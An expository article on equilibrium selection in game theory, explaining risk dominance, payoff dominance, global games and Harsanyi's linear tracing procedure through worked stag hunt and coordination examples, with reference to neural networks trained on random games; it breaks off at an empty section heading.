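# Which equilibrium do learning agents select when a game has several? Risk dominance, linear tracing and the evidence from 2x2 and 3x3 games

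## What does it mean for a game to have several equilibria?

A set of strategies, one for each player, is an equilibrium if no player can do better by changing only their own. This definition comes from *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950). Many games have several equilibria, and the definition gives no reason to expect one rather than another. Equilibrium selection is the part of game theory that deals with such games. In a 1988 book, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a theory that selects one equilibrium for every game. Two of its tools are risk dominance, which compares equilibria by how safe they are when each player is unsure what the other will do, and the linear tracing procedure, which starts from that uncertainty and moves step by step towards an equilibrium.

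A theorist can apply risk dominance and linear tracing by hand. But many agents reach equilibria by learning, including people in laboratory experiments, populations whose members copy successful strategies and, more recently, neural networks. The question is whether these learners select the same equilibrium as the theory. In *Deep Learning Across Games*, Condorelli and Furlan (2024) trained neural networks on about a billion random games and compared the networks' choices with Harsanyi and Selten's criterion.

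### Tables, strategies and best replies

In its simplest form, a two-player game is a table. One player, Row, picks a row and the other, Column, picks a column, and neither sees the other's choice first. Each cell lists Row's payoff and then Column's. The game is 2x2 if each player has two actions and 3x3 if each has three. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) also assumes that each player acts independently, without communicating or forming coalitions, which is why the theory is called non-cooperative.

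The standard example of a game with two attractive outcomes is the stag hunt, which takes its story from Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Hunters who all keep to their posts will catch a stag, but any of them may run off after a passing hare. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, reduces the story to two hunters. A hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, a share of a stag is worth 4, and hunting stag alone is worth 0.

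| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Stag and Hare are the pure strategies. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over them, such as Stag with probability 3/4 and Hare with probability 1/4. A pure strategy is the special case that puts all the probability on one action. When players are uncertain what the other will do, they compare expected payoffs. An expected payoff is the sum of the possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. If Column plays Stag with probability *p*, Row's expected payoff is 4*p* from Stag and 3 from Hare.

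A best reply is a strategy that earns the highest expected payoff against what the other player does. Here Stag is Row's best reply when 4*p* is greater than 3, that is, when *p* is above 3/4, and Hare is the best reply when *p* is below 3/4. At exactly 3/4, both actions and every mixture of them earn the same expected payoff. In any game, a player's expected payoff is linear in their own probabilities, so a mixture can never earn more than the best action in it, and it can be a best reply only if every action in it is one.

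### Three equilibria in one small table

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one if players can randomize over their actions.

In the stag hunt, a hunter who switches alone drops from 4 to 3 if both were hunting stag, and from 3 to 0 if both were hunting hare. Both cells are therefore equilibria, and both are strict, meaning that each player's strategy is the only best reply to the other's. The other two cells are not equilibria, because the hunter who hunts stag alone would do better by switching to hare.

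In the third equilibrium, which is mixed, each hunter chooses Stag with probability 3/4. Each is then indifferent between the two actions, so neither can gain by changing. Both choose Stag 9/16 of the time, both choose Hare 1/16 of the time, and only one chooses Stag the remaining 3/8 of the time. Each hunter's expected payoff is 3, the same as what a hunter gets for certain by choosing Hare.

A hunter who plays the mixed equilibrium has no positive reason to mix in that proportion, since any other choice would pay equally well. The proportion keeps the *other* hunter indifferent. If hares became worth 3.6 to Row alone, Row's probability of hunting stag would therefore stay at 3/4, while Column's would have to rise to 9/10. The mixed equilibrium is also fragile, because a hunter who believes the other will hunt stag with probability slightly above or below 3/4 does strictly better with one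 of the pure actions. It still satisfies the definition of an equilibrium, and Condorelli and Furlan note that a 2x2 game without ties has either a single equilibrium or two pure ones and a mixed one.

Games with several equilibria are not rare, and repetition can create them. In a prisoner's dilemma each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Skyrms supposes that the same pair will meet again with probability 0.6 after each round, and allows two strategies: always defect, or cooperate until the other defects and then retaliate. Two retaliators earn 7.5 each over the whole run, and two defectors earn 5 each. When a defector meets a retaliator, the defector earns 7 and the retaliator earns 4. These payoffs make the repeated game another stag hunt, with two strict equilibria.

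### When one equilibrium is better than the others

An equilibrium is payoff dominant if it gives every player more than any other equilibrium of the game does. In the stag hunt, (Stag, Stag) may seem the obvious choice because it is payoff dominant, giving each player 4 while the other two equilibria give each player 3. It is also the utilitarian equilibrium, the one with the largest sum of payoffs, at 8 against 6. A payoff-dominant equilibrium is always utilitarian, because the sum is larger when every player gets more, but a utilitarian equilibrium need not be payoff dominant. Many games have no payoff-dominant equilibrium.

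Nash's 1951 article contains a game with several equilibria. Later writers call this type of game the battle of the sexes, in which two people want to spend the evening together but disagree about where. The table below shows the game with Nash's action labels simplified.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 2 | −1, −4 |
| **B** | −4, −1 | 2, 1 |

Both (A, A) and (B, B) are strict equilibria. Column prefers the first and Row prefers the second, so neither is payoff dominant. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which Row plays A with probability 1/4 and Column plays A with probability 3/8, but it gives each player −1/4, which is worse for both than either pure equilibrium. Nash reports only that "empirical tests show a tendency toward" (A, A). The total payoff cannot explain this tendency, because it is 3 in both pure equilibria.

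Another weakness of the utilitarian criterion is that it depends on how one player's units compare with the other's, while best replies do not. Doubling all of Row's payoffs in this table leaves every best reply unchanged, but the sums become 4 and 5, so (B, B) becomes the utilitarian choice. Condorelli and Furlan fix the units by convention, scaling each player's payoffs to mean zero and variance one.

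Having several equilibria is not always a problem. Nash calls a game "solvable" if its equilibria are interchangeable, meaning that Row's strategy from one equilibrium and Column's from another also form an equilibrium. Two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, always have this property, so players in them need not worry about which equilibrium the opponent has in mind. The stag hunt does not have it. If one hunter plays Stag from the first equilibrium and the other plays Hare from the second, the result is not an equilibrium, and the hunter who chose Stag goes hungry.

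### Two senses of selecting

*The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) recounts that Nash's doctoral thesis gave two interpretations of equilibrium that appear in none of his other publications. They correspond to two meanings of "selecting an equilibrium".

On the first interpretation, an equilibrium is a rational prediction, meaning what rational players should expect of each other. In the stag hunt, this prediction is useful only if it picks out a single equilibrium, because a player who knows only that the other will follow some equilibrium strategy still doesn't know whether to hunt stag. Selecting an equilibrium in this sense requires a theory that takes a game's payoff table and returns one equilibrium, as Harsanyi and Selten's does.

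Nash called the second interpretation "mass action". In the passage of his thesis that *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* reproduces, the participants need not know the full structure of the game or reason about it in complex ways. They learn from experience which strategies do well. In this sense, a learning process selects an equilibrium by settling on it. Where it settles may depend on where it began or on luck, and it may never settle. The two senses of selection can lead to different results without either being wrong on its own terms, because a theory of what rational players should expect does not necessarily predict what learners will do.

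A procedure or a learner usually needs to start from a prior, which is a belief about the other player's action. The uniform prior gives every action the same probability. Under this prior, hunting stag in the stag hunt pays 2 on average and hunting hare pays 3, so hare looks better. Skyrms calls a player who reasons this way cautious, unlike the pessimist, who expects the worst and hunts hare however likely the other player is to hunt stag.

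Suppose two hunters each best-reply first to a prior belief about the other, and then to the other's last move. If both start with a belief above 3/4 that the other will hunt stag, they always hunt stag. If both start below 3/4, they always hunt hare. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the process ends at that equilibrium. If the two priors are plotted on a unit square, the basin of (Stag, Stag) covers 1/16 of the area and that of (Hare, Hare) covers 9/16. In the remaining 3/8, one hunter starts above 3/4 and the other below, so they choose different actions and then swap them every round, since each copies the other's last move. Basins depend on the learning process as well as the payoffs, so a learner with a longer memory might settle down from some of these same starting points.

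The evidence on selection comes from three kinds of learner. One plays a single game repeatedly and adjusts to the opponent's past play. Another is a population whose members usually choose the action with the higher payoff but occasionally make random errors. These errors eventually push the population out of any basin of attraction, so selection is judged by the share of time the population spends at each equilibrium rather than by where it started.

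The third kind trains across many different games. Condorelli and Furlan's networks almost never see the same game twice. Each network takes the whole payoff table as input, outputs a mixed strategy, and then adjusts its weights towards what would have earned more against the other network's strategy. It starts from random weights, not from a belief about a particular opponent. Training produces a rule that assigns a strategy to every table, so a pair of trained networks has the form of a theory in Nash's first sense, even though it was learned.

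### Why a third action matters

3x3 games are far more varied than 2x2 games and can have more equilibria. If we count only how each player ranks the outcomes, without ties, there are 576 different 2x2 games, while Condorelli and Furlan put the number of 3x3 games at around 131 billion. A game that pays both players 1 for choosing the same action and 0 otherwise has three equilibria when each player has two actions and seven when each has three. Of those seven, three are pure, three mix two actions, and one mixes all three.

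Adding an action to a game can have more important effects than changing the number of equilibria. An example is the stag hunt with a third action, Wait, and these payoffs.

| | Stag | Hare | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 2, 3.5 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 2.5 |
| **Wait** | 3.5, 2 | 2.5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game still has exactly three equilibria. (Stag, Stag) and (Hare, Hare) are still equilibria with the same payoffs, and Wait is not part of any pure equilibrium because it is never the best reply to a single action. Only the mixed equilibrium changes, with each player now choosing Hare with probability 2/3 and Wait with probability 1/3.

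Yet adding Wait changes which equilibrium the same learning process reaches. In the 2x2 game, two hunters who start from the uniform prior choose Hare and keep choosing it. In the larger game, the uniform prior gives Stag and Hare an expected payoff of 2 each and Wait 7/3, so both hunters wait. The best reply to Wait is Stag, so both then hunt stag, and neither has a reason to change. They end up at Stag instead of Hare, even though they wait for only one round. In a 2x2 game with two strict equilibria, a player's belief is a single probability, one threshold determines the best reply, and each action belongs to one of the equilibria. With three actions, the learning path can pass through an action that belongs to neither, and a comparison of Stag with Hare based only on the four cells where they meet would miss it.

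## When is an equilibrium of a 2x2 game risk dominant?

To compare two strict equilibria of a 2x2 game, Harsanyi and Selten need only four numbers, the deviation losses. A player's deviation loss at an equilibrium is the payoff that the player gives up by switching to the other action while the opponent stays. Call the equilibria A and B. Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be Row's and Column's losses from leaving A, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ their losses from leaving B. Equilibrium A is risk dominant if

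*u*₁*u*₂ > *v*₁*v*₂

and B is risk dominant if *v*₁*v*₂ is the larger product.

In the stag hunt, a hunter who deviates alone loses 1 at (Stag, Stag) and 3 at (Hare, Hare). The products of the two hunters' losses are 1 × 1 = 1 and 3 × 3 = 9, so (Hare, Hare) is risk dominant, even though both hunters would be better off at (Stag, Stag). Intuitively, a player who would lose a lot by leaving an equilibrium will stick to it despite some doubt about what the opponent will do.

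The 2025 text of Condorelli and Furlan describes the risk-dominant equilibrium as the one that "minimises the product of the losses", when it is the one that maximises it. Their wording would make (Stag, Stag) risk dominant. It must be a slip, because they also report that their networks keep choosing a pure equilibrium after its payoffs go up, and higher payoffs at an equilibrium make its product larger.

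The next game is less symmetric. Row loses 3 by leaving A and 2 by leaving B, while Column loses 1 by leaving A and 4 by leaving B.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

Row prefers (A, A) and Column prefers (B, B), so neither is payoff dominant. The product is 3 × 1 = 3 for (A, A) and 2 × 4 = 8 for (B, B), so (B, B) is risk dominant.

Adding the losses would also favour B here, by 6 to 4, but sums of losses, like sums of payoffs, depend on the units used for each player's payoffs. If Row's payoffs were four times as large, the sums would favour A by 13 to 12, but the products would still favour B, by 32 to 12, the same ratio as 8 to 3.

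The rule also selects an equilibrium in Nash's 1951 game, where comparing total payoffs does not. Row would lose 5 by deviating from (A, A) and Column would lose 6, while the losses from deviating from (B, B) are 3 for Row and 2 for Column. The products are 30 and 6, so (A, A) is risk dominant. Nash reported a tendency towards this equilibrium in empirical tests, which is consistent with the rule but weak evidence for it, since he made only a single remark and gave no data.

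### The test against a 50-50 opponent

In a symmetric game both players have the same loss *u* at A and the same loss *v* at B, so comparing the products amounts to comparing *u* with *v*. The action belonging to A earns (*u* − *v*)/2 more than the action belonging to B against an opponent who chooses each action with probability 1/2. The risk-dominant action is therefore the best reply to the uniform prior, and *Playing it Safe* (2023) defines risk dominance this way for symmetric games. In the stag hunt, Skyrms's cautious hunter chooses the risk-dominant action.

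"Risk" here means doubt about what the other player will do, rather than a dislike of gambling. A dislike of gambling can still affect which equilibrium is risk dominant, because the payoffs in the table are supposed to include it already. Suppose a hare is worth 3 in money and a share of a stag is worth 7. If the hunters care only about average earnings, Stag brings 3.5 against a 50-50 opponent and Hare brings 3, so (Stag, Stag) is risk dominant. If they value money by its square root, Stag brings about 1.32 and Hare about 1.73, so (Hare, Hare) is risk dominant.

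In an asymmetric game, the 50-50 test may favor different equilibria for the two players, as it does in the table above. Against a 50-50 opponent, Row earns 1.5 from A and 1 from B, while Column earns 0.5 from A and 2 from B. Row would play A, Column would play B, and both would get nothing. If the test favors the same equilibrium for both players, each loses more by deviating from it than from the other, so it also has the larger product of losses. Otherwise, the comparison also depends on the size of each player's preference.

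The product rule takes account of size through the players' thresholds, meaning how likely the other player must be to play A for a player to be willing to play it. The threshold is 2/5 for Row and 4/5 for Column. In general, the thresholds are *v*₁/(*u*₁ + *v*₁) and *v*₂/(*u*₂ + *v*₂), which add up to less than 1 exactly when *u*₁*u*₂ is greater than *v*₁*v*₂. Here they add up to 6/5, so B is risk dominant. The thresholds are also the probabilities of A in the mixed equilibrium, and *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2020) states the rule in that form.

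If we plot the two players' beliefs on a unit square, as we did for the two hunters earlier, both players want to play A on 3/5 × 1/5 = 3/25 of the square, and both want to play B on 2/5 × 4/5 = 8/25 of it. These areas are always in the same ratio as the products of losses. In the stag hunt they are 1/16 and 9/16, for products of 1 and 9. So the risk-dominant equilibrium of a 2x2 game is the one that both players want to play over the larger area. The link between risk dominance and basin size need not hold in larger games. *Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games* (Bukowski and Miękisz, 2018) shows that with more than two players the risk-dominant strategy can have the smaller basin of attraction, in a model where strategies spread in proportion to their success.

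If the products are equal, neither strict equilibrium is risk dominant. This happens when two people each get 2 at their own favourite meeting place, 1 at the other's and 0 if they miss each other. In such cases Harsanyi and Selten's theory selects the mixed equilibrium.

### Deriving the product rule from axioms

Many formulas would favour equilibria with large deviation losses, so the choice of a product needs a justification. Theorem 3.9.1 of Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 book justifies it by showing that the product rule is the only way of comparing two strict equilibria that satisfies a short list of axioms. An early version of the chapter circulated as a working paper, Harsanyi and Selten (1982), *A general theory of equilibrium selection in games. Chapter 3*. The axioms require the comparison to favour one equilibrium or declare a tie in every game, and they impose three other conditions.

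Symmetry requires that the names of players and actions not affect the comparison, so the two equilibria must tie if exchanging the players and relabelling the actions swaps the equilibria but leaves the game unchanged. Invariance requires the same result for any two games in which the players have the same best replies to every belief. Monotonicity requires that if an equilibrium risk dominates the other or ties with it, raising one player's payoff at that equilibrium and changing nothing else makes it risk dominant.

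The asymmetric game above shows how these requirements lead to the product. If we lower Column's payoff at (B, B) from 4 to 1.5, both products equal 3. We can then double all of Column's payoffs without changing any best reply. Now (A, A) gives Row 3 and Column 2, and (B, B) gives Row 2 and Column 3. The players' positions are mirror images, so symmetry requires a tie. By invariance, the game before the doubling was also a tie. Raising Column's payoff at (B, B) from 1.5 back to 4 must then make (B, B) risk dominant, by monotonicity. The same steps work for any 2x2 game with two strict equilibria, after we use invariance to set the payoffs for failing to coordinate to zero.

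The result depends most on the invariance axiom, which is also the easiest to dispute. If each hunter in the stag hunt loses 3 whenever the *other* hunter goes for the stag, best replies don't change, because neither hunter can influence their own penalty. But (Stag, Stag) now gives each hunter 1, while (Hare, Hare) still gives each 3, so (Hare, Hare) has become the payoff-dominant equilibrium. Anyone who accepts invariance must select the same equilibrium in both games, and so cannot use payoff dominance to select it.

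Condorelli and Furlan later tested their networks against versions of these axioms. In *An axiomatic theory of a risk dominance measure for bipolar games*, Selten (1995) used 11 axioms to extend the approach to a class of games that can have more than two players, each with two actions.

### Should payoff dominance come first?

Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 theory puts payoff dominance first and uses risk dominance only where payoff dominance does not decide, so it selects (Stag, Stag) in the stag hunt. A network's choice of Hare is consistent with risk dominance, the criterion Condorelli and Furlan used, but not with the full 1988 theory.

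The argument for putting payoff dominance first is that rational players can see what is good for all of them. Both hunters know that they do better at (Stag, Stag), and each knows that the other knows it. If both accept a theory of rationality that selects Stag, neither has a reason to deviate. The same is true of a theory that selects Hare, because any strict equilibrium is stable once everyone expects it. The argument is therefore incomplete without an independent reason for the hunters to expect the better equilibrium.

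Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that an agreement to hunt stag need not give the hunters that reason. Here is his example, with the actions renamed to match the stag hunt.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

(Stag, Stag) is payoff dominant, but (Hare, Hare) is risk dominant because its product of deviation losses is 49, compared with 1 for (Stag, Stag). Suppose one hunter promises to hunt stag. A hunter who means it wants the other to hunt stag too, because that raises the payoff from 0 to 9. But a hunter who plans to hunt hare also wants the other to hunt stag, because that raises the payoff from 7 to 8. Both would make the same promise, so hearing it gives the other hunter no information about the speaker's plan and no new reason to trust the speaker.

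This argument depends on the payoffs. In Skyrms's version a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, so a hunter who plans to chase hares gains nothing by falsely promising to hunt stag. A promise to hunt stag could therefore carry some information, at least if people prefer not to lie without a reason. Even for Aumann's own payoffs, Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin accepted the logic but suspected that talk would still lead to the efficient outcome, according to *Pre-play Communications and Credibility*, which tested Aumann's conjecture experimentally.

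Harsanyi and Selten knew the example before Aumann published it and discussed it in their book. They conceded that free communication might not be enough, and that anyone who considers payoff dominance essential to rationality has to build it into the concept from the start, which is a real drawback. Aumann's argument removes the most natural explanation of why players would trust each other to hunt stag, though it does not show that hunting stag is irrational when that trust already exists.

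Harsanyi later gave up the priority of payoff dominance. In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995), he measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, uses these measures to estimate a theoretical probability for every equilibrium, and selects the most probable one. The players' joint gain from one equilibrium over another is no longer a separate criterion. Researchers still use both payoff dominance and risk dominance, and *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) defines them side by side.

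### Risk dominance from slightly noisy payoffs

Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, give an argument for risk dominance that uses neither the axioms nor the linear tracing procedure. In what they call a global game, chance draws the payoff table from a class of tables, and each player observes it with a small error. They prove that in 2x2 games, as the errors shrink to zero, repeatedly eliminating dominated strategies forces the players to follow the risk-dominance criterion.

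The stag hunt can illustrate the steps. Suppose a hare is worth *x* instead of 3, where *x* is drawn uniformly from −2 to 6, and Stag still yields 4 with a partner and 0 without. Each hunter sees only a private reading of *x*, with an independent error drawn uniformly from −0.1 to 0.1.

A hunter whose reading is above 4 should hunt hare whatever the other does, because hunting stag never yields more than 4. A hunter whose reading is below 0 should hunt stag, because even a failed stag hunt yields 0.

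If a hunter's reading is exactly 4, the other hunter's reading is equally likely to be higher or lower, so the other hunter will choose Hare with probability at least 1/2. Stag is then worth at most 2 on average, far less than the hare, so Hare is the better choice at 4 and at readings slightly below it. With errors of this size, the level above which both hunters are sure to choose Hare drops from 4 to about 3.85.

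Each hunter can now repeat the reasoning, knowing that the other will choose Hare at any reading above 3.85. The level drops again, and keeps dropping as long as it is above 2, because a hunter whose reading is exactly at the level sees at least a 1/2 chance that the other will choose Hare and so expects at most 2 from Stag.

The same reasoning works upwards from 0. A hunter at the edge of the range where the other is sure to hunt stag expects at least 2 from hunting stag too, so this range expands until it also reaches 2. Each hunter therefore chooses Stag at readings below 2 and Hare above 2. The risk dominant equilibrium also changes from (Stag, Stag) to (Hare, Hare) when *x* is 2, because the deviation losses, 4 − *x* at (Stag, Stag) and *x* at (Hare, Hare), are equal there. With a reading of 3, a hunter knows that *x* is between 2.9 and 3.1 and that two stag hunters would do better than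 two hare hunters, but chooses Hare anyway.

Making the errors smaller removes the doubt about *x*, but however small they are, each hunter's reading is still equally likely to be the higher or the lower of the two. The uniform belief in the symmetric test follows here from what the hunters know, rather than being an arbitrary assumption.

In asymmetric games, the argument leads to the product rule. Row and Column may switch from A to B at different readings. At Row's switching point, Row assigns some probability to Column playing A, and at Column's switching point, Column assigns some probability to Row playing A. These two probabilities must add up to 1, because the first is the chance that the errors differ by less than a certain amount and the second is the chance that they differ by more. Each probability must also equal that player's threshold. So play changes from one equilibrium to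 the other where the thresholds add up to 1, which is where the products of the losses are equal.

Besides a little noise, the result requires that the class of possible tables include some in which Stag is dominant and some in which Hare is, even if such tables are very unlikely, because the reasoning starts from them. The reasoning can also take many rounds. Bringing the level down from 4 to 3 takes about eleven rounds with errors of up to 0.1 and about a hundred with errors of up to 0.01. Few people would reason that far, although players might arrive at the same cut-off by trial and error. *Playing it Safe* also points out that the theorem does not establish whether the same equilibrium would be selected if the players' risk aversion changed.

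Van Damme and Carlsson's argument also does not apply directly to Condorelli and Furlan's networks, because those networks are given the exact payoffs. If they choose the risk-dominant equilibrium, there must be another reason, perhaps the way they learn. Models of populations whose members make random errors also support risk dominance, without assuming noisy payoffs.

A 2024 lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare uses the concept of *p*-dominance to explain why a small amount of doubt can have such a large effect. An equilibrium is *p*-dominant if each player's strategy is a best reply whenever that player thinks the others will play their part with probability at least *p*. In the original stag hunt, (Stag, Stag) is *p*-dominant only if *p* is at least 3/4, while 1/4 is enough for (Hare, Hare). *p-Dominance and Belief Potential* (Shin, Rob and Morris, 1995) shows that an equilibrium is the only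 one to survive if it is *p*-dominant for some *p* below the belief potential, a number that depends on how information is distributed among the players.

Their condition also covers games with more than two actions, but some of these games have no equilibrium that meets it. In *Equilibrium selection in global games with strategic complementarities*, Frankel, Morris and Pauzner study larger games in which a higher action by one player makes higher actions more attractive to the others. They prove that vanishing noise still leaves a single outcome, but that outcome may depend on the details of the noise.

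## How does the linear tracing procedure choose an equilibrium?

The product rule covers only 2x2 games with two strict equilibria, but linear tracing works for finite games of any size. Harsanyi introduced it in *The tracing procedure* (1975), and he and Selten later made it the core of their theory of equilibrium selection. The procedure starts from a game and a prior about each player's action. Except in rare cases, it ends at a single equilibrium.

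It gets there through a family of intermediate games, one for each value of *t* from 0 to 1. They have the same players and actions as the original game, but each player's payoff is

(1 − *t*) × (payoff against the prior) + *t* × (payoff against the opponent's actual strategy).

For each value of *t* from 0 to 1, each player acts as if the opponent will follow the prior with probability 1 − *t* and their actual strategy with probability *t*. When *t* is 0, neither player's payoff depends on what the other does, so each plays a best reply to the prior. The game at *t* = 1 is the original game. The procedure starts with the best replies at *t* = 0 and follows a continuous path of equilibria of the intermediate games to *t* = 1, where it reaches an equilibrium of the original game.

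The path is meant to represent reasoning before the game, not repeated play. *Computation of the Nash Equilibrium Selected by the Tracing Procedure* (Herings and van den Elzen, 1998) describes players who best-reply to their initial beliefs, see that these beliefs are wrong, and keep adjusting their beliefs and replies until the beliefs are correct. Harsanyi subtitled his 1987 article *The tracing procedure* "A self-correcting reasoning procedure". Everyone starts from the same prior about any given player, so in principle each player could do the whole calculation alone.

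### Tracing a 2x2 game by hand

In the asymmetric game from the previous section, for example, Row's deviation losses are 3 at (A, A) and 2 at (B, B), and Column's are 1 and 4.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

Row's best reply to the uniform prior is A and Column's is B, so the path starts at (A, B). As *t* grows, each player gives more weight to the other's actual strategy. Row's payoff is 1.5(1 − *t*) from A and (1 − *t*) + 2*t* from B, which are equal when *t* is 1/5. Column's payoff is 0.5(1 − *t*) + *t* from A and 2(1 − *t*) from B, which are equal only when *t* is 3/5.

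Row therefore reaches the switching point first, at *t* = 1/5, where it is indifferent between A and B. Every mixture of A and B by Row, together with B by Column, is an equilibrium of that intermediate game, and the path runs through these mixtures from (A, B) to (B, B) while *t* stays at 1/5. After that, both players prefer B, Row because Column plays B, and Column because of both Row's play and the prior. The path stays at (B, B) until *t* = 1, so linear tracing selects (B, B), which is also the risk-dominant equilibrium.

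The outcome depends on which player gives in first. The procedure uses the same *t* for both players, which assumes that they abandon their priors at the same speed, but two people need not do so. If Column's *t* rose more than three times as fast as Row's, it would reach 3/5 before Row's reached 1/5, and the path would end at (A, A).

### Why the uniform prior leads to the product rule

The same calculation works for any 2x2 game with two strict equilibria. Suppose first that A is each player's best reply to the uniform prior. Then the path starts at (A, A) and stays there, because A is the best reply to both the prior and the opponent's actual play at every *t*. As the previous section showed, (A, A) is then also risk dominant. The same holds for B if both players start there.

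In the remaining case the players start at different actions. Let Row be the one who starts at A, so that *u*₁ is greater than *v*₁ and *v*₂ is greater than *u*₂. Against the prior, Row gains (*u*₁ − *v*₁)/2 by playing A instead of B. Against Column's actual choice of B, Row loses *v*₁ by doing so. Row switches when (1 − *t*)(*u*₁ − *v*₁)/2 equals *tv*₁, which gives

*t* = (*u*₁ − *v*₁)/(*u*₁ + *v*₁).

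By the same reasoning, Column switches from B to A at

*t* = (*v*₂ − *u*₂)/(*u*₂ + *v*₂).

The path ends at (B, B) if Row's switching time is the smaller one, that is, if

(*u*₁ − *v*₁)(*u*₂ + *v*₂) < (*v*₂ − *u*₂)(*u*₁ + *v*₁).

Multiplying out and cancelling common terms leaves *u*₁*u*₂ < *v*₁*v*₂, which is the condition for (B, B) to be risk dominant. If Column's time is smaller, the inequality reverses and the path ends at (A, A). Linear tracing from the uniform prior therefore selects the risk-dominant equilibrium in every 2x2 game that has one.

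A switching time measures how strongly a player prefers their starting action, relative to what is at stake for them. The player with the weaker preference by this measure is the one who switches. Changing the units of a player's payoffs doesn't affect their switching time, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same number.

### Where should the prior come from?

Other priors can lead to a different equilibrium. If both players in the game above expect the other to choose A with probability 9/10, both start at A and stay there, even though (B, B) is risk dominant. In the stag hunt, tracing ends at (Stag, Stag) from 1/12 of the possible pairs of priors and at (Hare, Hare) from the other 11/12. Hunters who copied each other's last move would swap actions forever from 3/8 of the pairs. Tracing reaches an equilibrium from all of these except ties, because one hunter switches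 to the other's action first, but the choice of prior still needs a justification.

Harsanyi and Selten's answer, when comparing two equilibria, is the bicentric prior. Suppose Row is sure that Column will play their part in either (A, A) or (B, B), but does not know which. Let *z* be the probability that Row gives to A. Row's best reply is A if *z* is above Row's threshold, *v*₁/(*u*₁ + *v*₁). Column does not know Row's *z* and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Column therefore expects Row to play A with probability

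1 − *v*₁/(*u*₁ + *v*₁) = *u*₁/(*u*₁ + *v*₁).

Row expects Column to play A with probability *u*₂/(*u*₂ + *v*₂), for the same reason. These two probabilities form the bicentric prior. The uniform distribution is now one level higher, describing what Column thinks about Row's belief. Row's action follows from that belief and Row's payoffs.

In the example, Row plays A with probability 3/5 and Column plays A with probability 1/5 under the bicentric prior. Column prefers A only if Row plays it with probability above 4/5, and Row prefers A only if Column plays it with probability above 2/5, so both players choose B straight away.

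The players' best replies to the prior always agree when one equilibrium is risk dominant. Column's best reply is A if *u*₁/(*u*₁ + *v*₁) is greater than *v*₂/(*u*₂ + *v*₂), and Row's is A if *u*₂/(*u*₂ + *v*₂) is greater than *v*₁/(*u*₁ + *v*₁). Cross-multiplying turns both conditions into *u*₁*u*₂ > *v*₁*v*₂. The path starts at the risk-dominant equilibrium and never leaves it, so in such a 2x2 game the bicentric prior alone determines which equilibrium is selected. With three actions, the best replies to the prior need not form an equilibrium, and the choice of prior can matter.

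### Why there is a path, and when it splits

Nash's theorem guarantees that every intermediate game has an equilibrium, but not that these equilibria join into a path. In a two-player game without ties, fixing which actions each player uses leaves one quantity free in the equilibrium conditions, so the solutions form a line. The line ends where an action in use falls to probability zero or an unused action becomes a best reply. Exactly one new line starts at that point, with that action removed or added, so the path continues.

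Herings and Peeters (2006), in *Homotopy Methods to Compute Equilibria in Game Theory*, compare following the path to running through a haunted house where no room has more than two doors. The runner leaves each room by the door they did not use to enter. They never enter the same room twice, because that room would need a third door. The house has finitely many rooms, so the run must end in a room with only one door. In the tracing procedure, the starting point is the only endpoint at *t* = 0, so the path must end at *t* = 1.

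Other paths can exist beside this one. In the example, (A, A) is an equilibrium of the intermediate games only when *t* is at least 3/5. If we follow it backwards from *t* = 1, Column becomes indifferent at 3/5 and shifts towards B. The path then turns back and reaches *t* = 1 at the mixed equilibrium. Apart from exceptional games, paths like this connect all the equilibria that tracing does not select in pairs, so the total number of equilibria, including the selected one, is odd.

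Along the main path, *t* may also fall for a while before it rises again. This fits poorly with the idea that players gradually correct their beliefs, because they would have to trust the prior more after they had begun to discard it.

Herings and van den Elzen call linear tracing "feasible" if at least one path leads from the prior to an equilibrium and "well defined" if exactly one does. They credit Schanuel, Simon and Zame with proving that it is always feasible, and Harsanyi with proving that it is well defined in almost all games for a given prior. "Almost all" means that if the payoffs were drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the probability of an exception would be zero.

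However, people do not choose the games they study that way, and symmetric payoffs can produce exceptions. In the earlier meeting game, for example, each person gets 2 at their own favourite place and 1 at the other's. From the uniform prior, each starts by going to their own favourite place, and both switching times are 1/3. At that point the path splits into three branches. One leads to the pure equilibrium in which Row switches, another to the pure equilibrium in which Column switches, and the third to the mixed equilibrium.

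Harsanyi's logarithmic tracing procedure deals with these cases. It gives each player a small bonus that depends on the logarithms of the probabilities they assign to their own actions. The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so players give every action some probability. The bonus leaves each player a single best reply to the prior, even when two actions are equally good, and replaces the corners of the path with smooth curves. A smooth curve can continue in only one way, even where others branch off. As the bonus shrinks to zero, the end of the curve approaches an equilibrium of the original game. According to Herings and van den Elzen, the result is the same as that of linear tracing whenever linear tracing is well defined.

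In the meeting game, swapping the players and the labels of the places leaves the game and the uniform prior unchanged but turns each pure equilibrium into the other. A procedure that selects only one equilibrium, and does not depend on how players and actions are labelled, must therefore select the mixed one.

### Following the path on a computer

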